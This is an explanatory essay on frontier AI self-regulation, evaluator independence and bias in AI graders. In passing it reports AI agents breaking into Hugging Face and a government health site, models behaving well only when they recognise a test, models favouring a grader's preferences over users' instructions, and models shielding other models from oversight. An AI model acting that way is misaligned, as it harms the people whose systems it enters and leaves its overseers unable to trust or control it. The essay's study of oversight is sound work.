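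The plan then lost its government supervisor. According to Li Jia's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, the White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the order's failure to a lack of support inside the administration, which the same opposition may have caused.

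The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on the industry to coordinate. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. The body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator later reported that it had launched in October, but this is unconfirmed, so the authority is best treated as a plan.

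According to Li Jia, the authority would

- support outside testing of models before their release,
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents,
- define how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made, and
- accredit independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. They wanted the authority's tests to supplement CAISI's but had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. The companies have also not said what enforcement powers the authority would have, which is a more serious gap.

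The companies also had not decided who would lead it. Candidates for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Two possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both know the subject unusually well, but Barnes could be advising a body that accredits her own organisation or its competitors, and Christiano could be advising one that sets rules for OpenAI. Li Jia adds that the group had not yet formally approached some of its candidates.

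Zuckerberg objects that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Huang made a more basic objection, calling predictions that AI could destroy humanity "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and would lose sales in a slowdown, though that does not make Huang wrong. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to respond to public worry.

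### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the report about the Standards Authority, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but argues that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Meta and Nvidia signed even though their leaders had opposed new regulation, probably because the accord leaves each company in charge of its own controls.

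A White House task force oversees the accord. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted its charter. On 3 December its members met the six companies to set the first deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
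| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce controls to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

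Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that mislead the public, so it might still pursue a company that publicly and falsely claimed to have met its promises, but this would not penalize weak standards.

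The order of the deadlines is odd, since a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but would then be judging its own work. If each company sets its own minimum standards, it could also pass an audit by setting them low, just as a badly polluting chemical plant could if it set its own pollution limits. Each company also hires its own auditor, and a similar arrangement seems to have made some peer reviews of audit firms too friendly.

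### The companies' case

The companies' best argument for regulating one another is that the American government is not ready to regulate them. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic. If a government rules out people with experience at the leading companies, it will struggle to find anyone who can test their models. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, rather than a regulator that the White House controls. Texas raised the same worry about political control on a smaller scale when it gave its governor a majority of the seats on the judicial commission.

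Common standards would also avoid duplicated work. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that if outside assessors check models against the same specifications, organisations in different countries can rely on one another's results. OpenAI also wants a durable American framework and a stronger CAISI, so its support for industry standards is not an argument against public oversight.

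These arguments justify using the industry's knowledge and money, but not letting it control the standards. Britain's medical tribunals and the PCAOB both draw on practitioners' knowledge without putting the profession in charge.

### Leniency

Critics of Hassabis's proposal mostly pointed to FINRA. Kahn cites complaints that FINRA favours the firms that fund it, and a former head of enforcement's view that its fines are too low to change large firms' behaviour. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said self-regulation was "not viable". The NASD's treatment of dealers in the 1990s is stronger evidence for the critics than most of these comments, because investigators documented it from recordings and internal papers. But the SEC supervised the NASD throughout, whereas the Standards Authority would start with no supervisor.

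Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to the way bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards, which would need money from outside the industry. Groups with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the tests. This separation would give the companies less influence over what counts as safe, but the standards body would need a donor or a legislature willing to fund it every year.

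Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, accepted that there were practical reasons to begin with voluntary rules, but he wanted a clear timetable for making them compulsory and independent audits of whether companies followed them. Under Hassabis's proposal, the tests would become compulsory only after they had proved "effective and robust". Somebody would have to decide when they had met that standard, and a company that preferred voluntary tests could keep finding faults in them.

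### Barriers to entry

The opposite worry is that the rules will be strict enough to keep smaller companies out. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process. As a hypothetical example, if approval cost $5 million per model, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025 per cent of it on each approval, and one with $50 million would spend 10 per cent.

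Li Jia reports that the authority itself would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. A low threshold could burden challengers whose models pose little danger, even though the usual answer to worries about entry is that the rules would cover only frontier models, which small companies cannot afford to build. If the authority set the threshold high or updated it slowly, its own members might escape evaluation. Stigler's worry about entry and the public's worry about leniency therefore both depend on the same technical decision, and open-model developers fear that they will have no part in making it.

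Staying outside could also put a company at a disadvantage. Hassabis expects "frontier" status to carry prestige, and business customers may come to treat an evaluation as a mark of quality. Chemical makers seem to have gained a better reputation from Responsible Care without cutting their pollution faster than other companies. The founders of the Standards Authority could benefit in the same way even if its standards didn't change their models.

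### Antitrust

In September the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to letting his competitors write the guardrails, not to guardrails themselves. Under American antitrust law, whether such a group is legal depends mostly on what its members agree to do. Competitors can often legally agree on how to test a product, but they take a much greater legal risk if they agree to delay their products or to stop others from selling theirs.

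The slowdown Hassabis described would fall into the riskier category. If three companies all postponed their next models by six months, each would save money without losing customers to the others. Even if their reason were sincere, it may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

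Government supervision would have helped protect the authority from antitrust suits. North Carolina's dental board could not claim immunity without such supervision, and a private authority has a weaker claim than a state board. The legal risk might stop the authority from shutting out rivals, but it could also make it reluctant to discipline its own members. That risk was one reason the chemical makers' association was reluctant to discipline its own.

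### Regulators with legal powers

Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would instead legislate safety duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator, advised by the Australian AI Safety Institute, would enforce these duties with "significant penalties".

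The government has not yet published a draft law, a start date, the size of the penalties or a definition of the companies the law would cover. It could be years before anyone knows how strict the regulator is.

The announcement came on the same day as the findings of a government review into how OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got into an Australian government health website. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure of it inadequate. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including that it consider compulsory reporting deadlines and explore legal protection for people who report incidents and near misses. The episode is a good argument against leaving disclosure to the companies. An industry body might have set a better reporting rule, but it could not have forced a company to tell a foreign government anything.

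Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself and tell the company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, a maximum of $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. The Commission still depends on the companies for much of its information, so these powers do not rule out capture.

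In the United States, Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework on 7 October under which a federal agency would write the safety standards. Government testers and independent experts would test models continuously, and developers would have to give them the access they needed, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Independent auditors would check that a developer had met the standards before it released a model. The framework is close to what the Standards Authority's founders say they want, but with public standards and a legal right of access. Congress had gone into its pre-election recess without advancing any comprehensive AI bill.

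### Whether the authority could be strict

The earlier cases suggest five features to look for in a peer body. The American arrangements differ on all of them.

| Feature | Hassabis's proposal | Reported Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Undecided, with Meta and many open-model developers probably outside the first evaluations | Six companies that chose to sign |
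| Access | Models shortly before release | Undecided whether the authority tests models itself | An auditor that each company hires |
| Penalties | Eventually, exclusion from the American market | Unknown | None for missing a deadline |
| Publication | Companies publish descriptions of their models and tests | Rules for reporting incidents, with the audience unclear | Companies announce how they will introduce controls |
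| Backstop | Federal oversight | No government overseer | A task force without power to punish |

Compulsory membership matters most when safety testing delays releases. Suppose the three founders each wait 30 days for tests while a competitor outside the authority releases its model immediately. The founders will lose customers with every release, and their sales staff will press for shorter tests. Only a government can make the competitor wait too. But as Kahn points out, a rule about selling models in the United States would not cover one that a foreign government built for its own military.

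Access has to cover more than finished products. According to Li Jia, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test. An inspection 30 days before a product's release would come too late to prevent that kind of accident. Nguyen and colleagues write that evaluators now get access at each company's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time, so a company could stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it disliked. They propose multi-year agreements that cover unreleased systems and tie the companies' funding to access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or its access.

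Even a tester with full access may not know how to interpret the results. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the science of these tests is immature and that models change between tests. They would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model. That makes sense for a product that may change every few weeks. But this kind of certification produced no measurable improvement in the chemical industry, so the authority would also need to check outcomes, such as how often a company's agents broke out of their test environments.

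The authority could impose penalties without new legislation if its members signed contracts agreeing to pay them. The penalties would have to be large. If a company earned $500 million by releasing a model a month early, a $10 million fine for skipping the tests would be a minor expense. The contracts would bind only the companies that signed them, and a company that expected a heavy penalty might leave the authority.

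Publishing results is harder for AI than for most of the industries compared here. A detailed report on how a model can attack computer networks would help attackers, and Nguyen and colleagues think a body with early access to every frontier model would become a leading target for spies. They suggest publishing overall ratings, giving detailed findings only to the company, and classifying the most sensitive details. The history of audit firms supports publishing the ratings, since clients reacted to the overall grade, among other things.

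The plan's greatest weakness is that the Standards Authority has no government regulator behind it, as INPO has the NRC. The Authority could copy part of that arrangement by giving CAISI a permanent right to read its files and question its testers. Its founders might even want such an inspector, for the reason Núñez Errázuriz gives, which is that it would make their promises believable. CAISI could not block a release on its own, but it could report the problems it found to agencies with more power.

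If DeMarzo and colleagues' model applies here, the companies should lose interest in strict rules when the government does. So far the evidence is mixed. The three companies kept planning after the executive order stalled, so the threat of that order cannot have been their only motive. But the White House had told them to agree first and left open whether it would act later, and regulators abroad were becoming more active. When the authority publishes a charter, outsiders can compare it with the functions reported in September. If the charter drops outside testing and auditor accreditation, and the prospect of American legislation has faded by then, that would be early evidence for the model.

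## AI evaluators, and who checks them

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI company's models or examines its safety practices. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would accredit independent auditors, and the White House accord asks each company to hire one. A few small non-profits have much of the experience in this work. Evaluators do not sell competing models, so they are not the companies' peers in the way that judges are peers of other judges. But they need the companies' permission for most of their work, and they recruit from the same small community of researchers as the companies do.

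### What an evaluator does

Evaluators usually give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests are for capabilities, such as hacking or advanced biology, and others are for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody asked for. An evaluator may also examine the company's safety procedures. If the results are worrying, the company can postpone the release or make the model refuse certain requests.

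METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, focuses on the risk that people will lose control of AI systems. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce studies deception and manipulation, among other things, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology.

No AI evaluator can promise that a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a result holds outside the test. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and may behave well only because they have recognised one. Mallen still thinks the tests are useful. He says there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a distant goal.

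These limits make a lax evaluator hard to identify. If an evaluator passes a model that later causes harm, it may have been lenient, or it may have used the best available test and missed the problem. If the model causes no harm, the evaluator may have been lucky.

### Payment and ownership

METR says it takes no money from frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Donors may spread their commitments over several years, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, METR can probably risk displeasing a company more easily than it could two years ago.

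METR refuses fees from AI companies but gets other benefits from them. It has disclosed that it can use their products without paying for all the computing power it consumes, and that it works with models the public cannot use. It acknowledged that both give it a reason to keep relations "cordial".

Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In September it announced that Faculty staff would work inside Anthropic. Under a separate arrangement, Accenture promotes Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. To use invented figures, if the evaluation were worth $5 million to Accenture and the promotion arrangement $100 million, a harsh report could put $105 million at risk, and a rule that covered only the evaluation fee would miss most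 of the problem.

Anthropic conceded that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. It said it was paying Accenture because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from a shared pool or from governments. A pool would help only if AI companies could not choose their own evaluators, because otherwise an evaluator with a reputation for harshness would lose work regardless of who paid.

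Owning shares can create a conflict of interest even without any fee. A researcher who leaves an AI company for an evaluator may still own stock in the company worth several years' salary, and a damaging report could reduce its value. An evaluator's owners may also hope to sell it to an AI company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the evaluator Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the owners of a start-up that has attracted such interest still have a reason to stay on good terms with the possible buyer.

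### Access and time

Companies' main influence over an evaluator that takes no fees is probably their control of access. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

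Even if the companies are only hurrying to release their models and don't mean to weaken the tests, the effect on the tests is much the same. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

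More time to test finished models would not solve everything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model might also do damage inside the company before anyone outside can use it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work within the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain work and influence from this arrangement, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

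### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

After the break-in, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its internal records. Two worked for METR, which said it accepted no payment for the inquiry. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

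The three researchers could not read everything in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The researchers were open about this, so readers can discount the findings. But a larger team with more time would have needed the agents less.

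Even so, the inquiry is evidence that OpenAI had not captured its evaluators. The findings shook the AI field, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators much greater access soon afterwards. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). METR has also published uncomfortable findings about Anthropic. Its November report on how much the company was using AI to speed up the development of new models led to calls for regulation.

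However, it was unusually easy for OpenAI to be open about the Hugging Face case. The victim was another company, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the break-in secret. In the model of disclosure described earlier, the probability of exposure was already high. An incident confined to OpenAI's own computers would be a harder test of whether the company would invite outsiders in.

### Job moves, family ties and shared outlook

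*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the inquiry had finished. If so, his seat is no reason to distrust the inquiry, though METR now has good reason to keep his spouse off its later assessments of OpenAI.

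Christiano and METR's head, Beth Barnes, are also reportedly candidates to advise the Standards Authority on science. They could recuse themselves from any decision about accrediting METR, but the field is so small that their replacements might have similar connections.

People also move between the companies and the evaluators. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who had just left for METR. AI companies and safety officials defend such moves, saying that the field has always been close-knit and that people who have worked on these models are well suited to test them. The PCAOB likewise hired inspectors who had spent years at audit firms. Moves from evaluators to companies are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a company may soften a report long before applying.

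Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about an AI catastrophe. The two complaints are partly in tension, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has little reason to overlook a dangerous model. But that person may have friends at a company that says it shares the same fear, and may trust its explanations too readily. Kwak found that bank regulators tended to favor people in their own social networks, and the same could happen with AI evaluators.

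Evaluators with different backgrounds may notice different faults. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, complained to Axios that many evaluations do not measure how often models create security holes in software. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so he has an interest in pointing this out. AI companies could test whether a shared outlook affects evaluations by giving the same model, for the same length of time, to METR and to a contractor with no ties to METR's field. If METR consistently reported fewer problems, and the extra problems the contractor found were real, that would support the critics.

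### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 three former OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that the company had dismissed them the week before. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

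Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him in person, without giving details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied doing so. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Wang saying that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next".

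OpenAI disputes this. It said a thorough investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had also uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It did not say publicly what the breach was, saying it usually keeps employment matters private. It also said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives the company's statement at length.

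Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The Wall Street Journal's sources alleged that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation (quoted by Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). If they did, OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss them, since a company cannot let each employee decide which secrets to share; otherwise, it punished them for helping with an inquiry it had invited. The answer depends largely on what OpenAI had told them they could say to METR, which neither side has published.

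The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking, whichever account is true. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. Law clerks have a similar reason not to complain about judges, though they at least have a formal complaint procedure. A written list of what employees may tell an evaluator, agreed before the work begins, would protect honest employees and make a real leak easier to prove.

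### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". The Accenture team at Anthropic was the first to start, and was to have access like an employee's. In October Anthropic was still discussing parts of such an arrangement with METR and other non-profits, which planned to use their own money.

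On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations for a first, experimental phase, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it is to examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with a list of employees they may talk to |
| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and later the systems that monitor its models | Less access than METR had proposed |
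| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI must approve |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. Goodfire will help OpenAI's staff find and fix faults, so its role looks more like technical help than oversight.

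Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

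Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI offered. He said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, as well as transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision publicly during the talks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) points out that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

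Both men could be describing the same offer. The largest training run a company has ever carried out is a lot of material, but Apollo is supposed to find out both whether training encouraged models to work against OpenAI and whether they have done so during internal use. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful if Apollo explained exactly what was missing. Apollo's willingness to criticise OpenAI during the project is a sign that it has not been captured, though the next evaluator may notice whether OpenAI invites Apollo back.

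### What an evaluator may publish

The contracts limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently.

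Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds a record of the shutdown, it can report it. If it finds no record and OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. Readers might guess that something was wrong, but they wouldn't know whether it was a brief lapse or a serious danger. But OpenAI could fairly object to Apollo publishing one employee's misunderstanding of a rumour.

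Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That last restriction is serious if, as Apollo argues, some of the worst risks arise before a model's release.

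Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. The committee is a check on OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the same organisation, so it can't serve as an independent last resort. Transluce has also reserved the right to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If all four evaluators published this information in the same format, readers could at least compare how OpenAI had treated them.

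### Who would discipline a lax evaluator

Companies may put pressure on strict evaluators, but an evaluator could also be careless or too friendly without any pressure. Somebody would then have to notice and act.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, offer the fullest set of rules. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a waiting period for people moving between companies and auditors, in either direction. They also propose standard contract terms to make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. They call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

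One proposal grades AI audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best of current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, the auditor sees more private information and examines the company as a whole. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but according to the proposal neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Labelling each report with its level would prevent a company from presenting a four-day test as a thorough audit.

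Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to discipline auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This is the only proposal here designed from the start to deal with lax auditors, but the body does not exist. Evaluators also helped to design it. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, although the paper states that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement is a mild form of peer regulation, which would matter more if evaluators also chose the new body's leaders.

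Evaluators already use AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Those who adopt it answer questions about their conflicts of interest and the conditions they worked under, which is how SecureBio's missing days became known. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and disclosing poor conditions does not show whether the evaluator did good work under them. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, so evaluators are setting their own standards, much as audit firms once did.

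In 2025 Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed another approach, in which governments license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, fears that without government oversight evaluators would start "rubber-stamping" to keep the companies' business. Fathom helped to draft the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes such organisations and that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026.

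California acted first, in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for these organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both bills since August. OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, though it would prefer a federal requirement. The companies' support is weak evidence about how strict the laws are, because a company might welcome a demanding audit that reassured its customers or an easy one that kept a tougher regulator away.

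| Arrangement | Who could act against a lax evaluator |
|---|---|
| An evaluator that a company hires under the White House accord | Mainly the company, which may prefer a lax one |
| AEF-1 | No official body, though readers can compare what evaluators disclose |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | A new non-profit that could withdraw accreditation |
| Fathom's model | The government that issued the licence |
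| California's framework and registry | The state, to the extent that it can remove an organisation's approval or listing |

Licensing AI evaluators deters lax work only if the licensing body checks their evaluations without waiting for complaints. Medical boards can revoke licences, but those that rely on complaints may never hear about the worst cases. An AI company that is satisfied with its evaluation is even less likely to complain that the evaluator was too lenient.

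AI evaluations are easier to check than medical treatment because someone else can repeat them. If the company stored the exact version of the model that the first evaluator tested, the licensing body could order a blind second check like the one suggested earlier for audit firms. It could also plant a known fault in a test model and see which evaluators find it. An evaluator that repeatedly missed faults that others found would have to explain why, even if nobody could prove that it had tried to please the company.

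### When AI models grade AI models

Evaluators often have more material than people can read, so they use AI models to judge some of it. If these models grade their own answers, or those of related models, too highly, the biased grades could end up in a report that humans signed.

To measure a grader's bias toward its own answers, a researcher shows it pairs of answers to the same question, one its own and one from another model. The researcher removes the names and shows each pair in both orders, in case the grader favors whichever answer comes first. An unbiased grader may still pick its own answer more than half the time because its answers are better, so the researcher needs questions with known correct answers, such as mathematical problems, or programming tasks whose code a computer can test.

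Here is an example with invented figures. In 400 pairs, exactly one of the two answers is correct.

| Which answer is correct | Pairs | Grader picks its own | Grader is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's | 250 | 240 | 4% |
| The other model's | 150 | 60 | 40% |

The grader picks its own answer in 300 of the 400 pairs, or 75 per cent. A perfect grader would have picked that answer in 62.5 per cent, so only the 12.5-percentage-point difference needs explaining. Most of the grader's mistakes favour its own answers, which looks like bias.

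This may still not be favouritism, since a model that gets a problem wrong because it can't do the mathematics will probably misjudge anyone's answer to it. To check, the researcher can replace the grader's wrong answers with an unrelated model's answers that contain the same mistakes. If the grader prefers those wrong answers 35 per cent of the time, 35 of the 40 points in the last row probably come from poor mathematics and only five from a preference for its own work. Repeating the test with another model from the same company would show whether the grader also favours related models.

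Essays and safety reports have no answer key, so researchers have to compare the AI grader's judgments with those of people who do not know which model wrote each text. This is less reliable than using an answer key, because people have biases of their own and may prefer longer or more confident answers.

AI graders can mislead even when they don't favour themselves. During reinforcement learning, a grader's scores often decide which behaviour earns a reward. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work by Apollo and OpenAI showed models can increasingly put the grader's preferences ahead of the user's instructions as this training goes on. A high score from the same grader may then show only that the model has learned what the grader rewards. Researchers have also begun to study whether models will shield other models from oversight.

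### Where the comparison with human peers fails

Most explanations for leniency among human peers do not apply to AI graders. A grader doesn't meet the model it evaluates at conferences, depend on it for referrals or live off the same fees. If a grader prefers text that resembles its own, the cause may simply be familiarity with the style. Researchers can test that by having another model rewrite the answers, but rewriting would do little to remove a doctor's bias toward a friend.

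Adding copies of an AI grader to a panel is likely to help less than adding doctors to a medical board. Law and Hansen found that larger medical boards took disciplinary action more often. Doctors can also draw on different careers when they judge a case, while copies of one grader are likely to miss the same things. If the grader overlooks a certain kind of deception in 5 per cent of transcripts, its copies may well overlook it in the same transcripts, whereas ten graders that erred independently would almost never all miss the same one. Graders from different companies may be less alike, but their errors may not be independent, since companies train models on much of the same public text.

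AI graders are far easier to examine than human judges, because a researcher can show a grader the same case a thousand times, changing only the name of the model under review, and measure whether the verdict changes. But the result applies only to the version tested, and the company that owns the grader can replace it the next day. An evaluator that relies on a company's grader should therefore keep a fixed copy, or at least record the version, and have people reread a random sample of its verdicts. Otherwise a company could change the grader that reviews its own models without anyone outside noticing.
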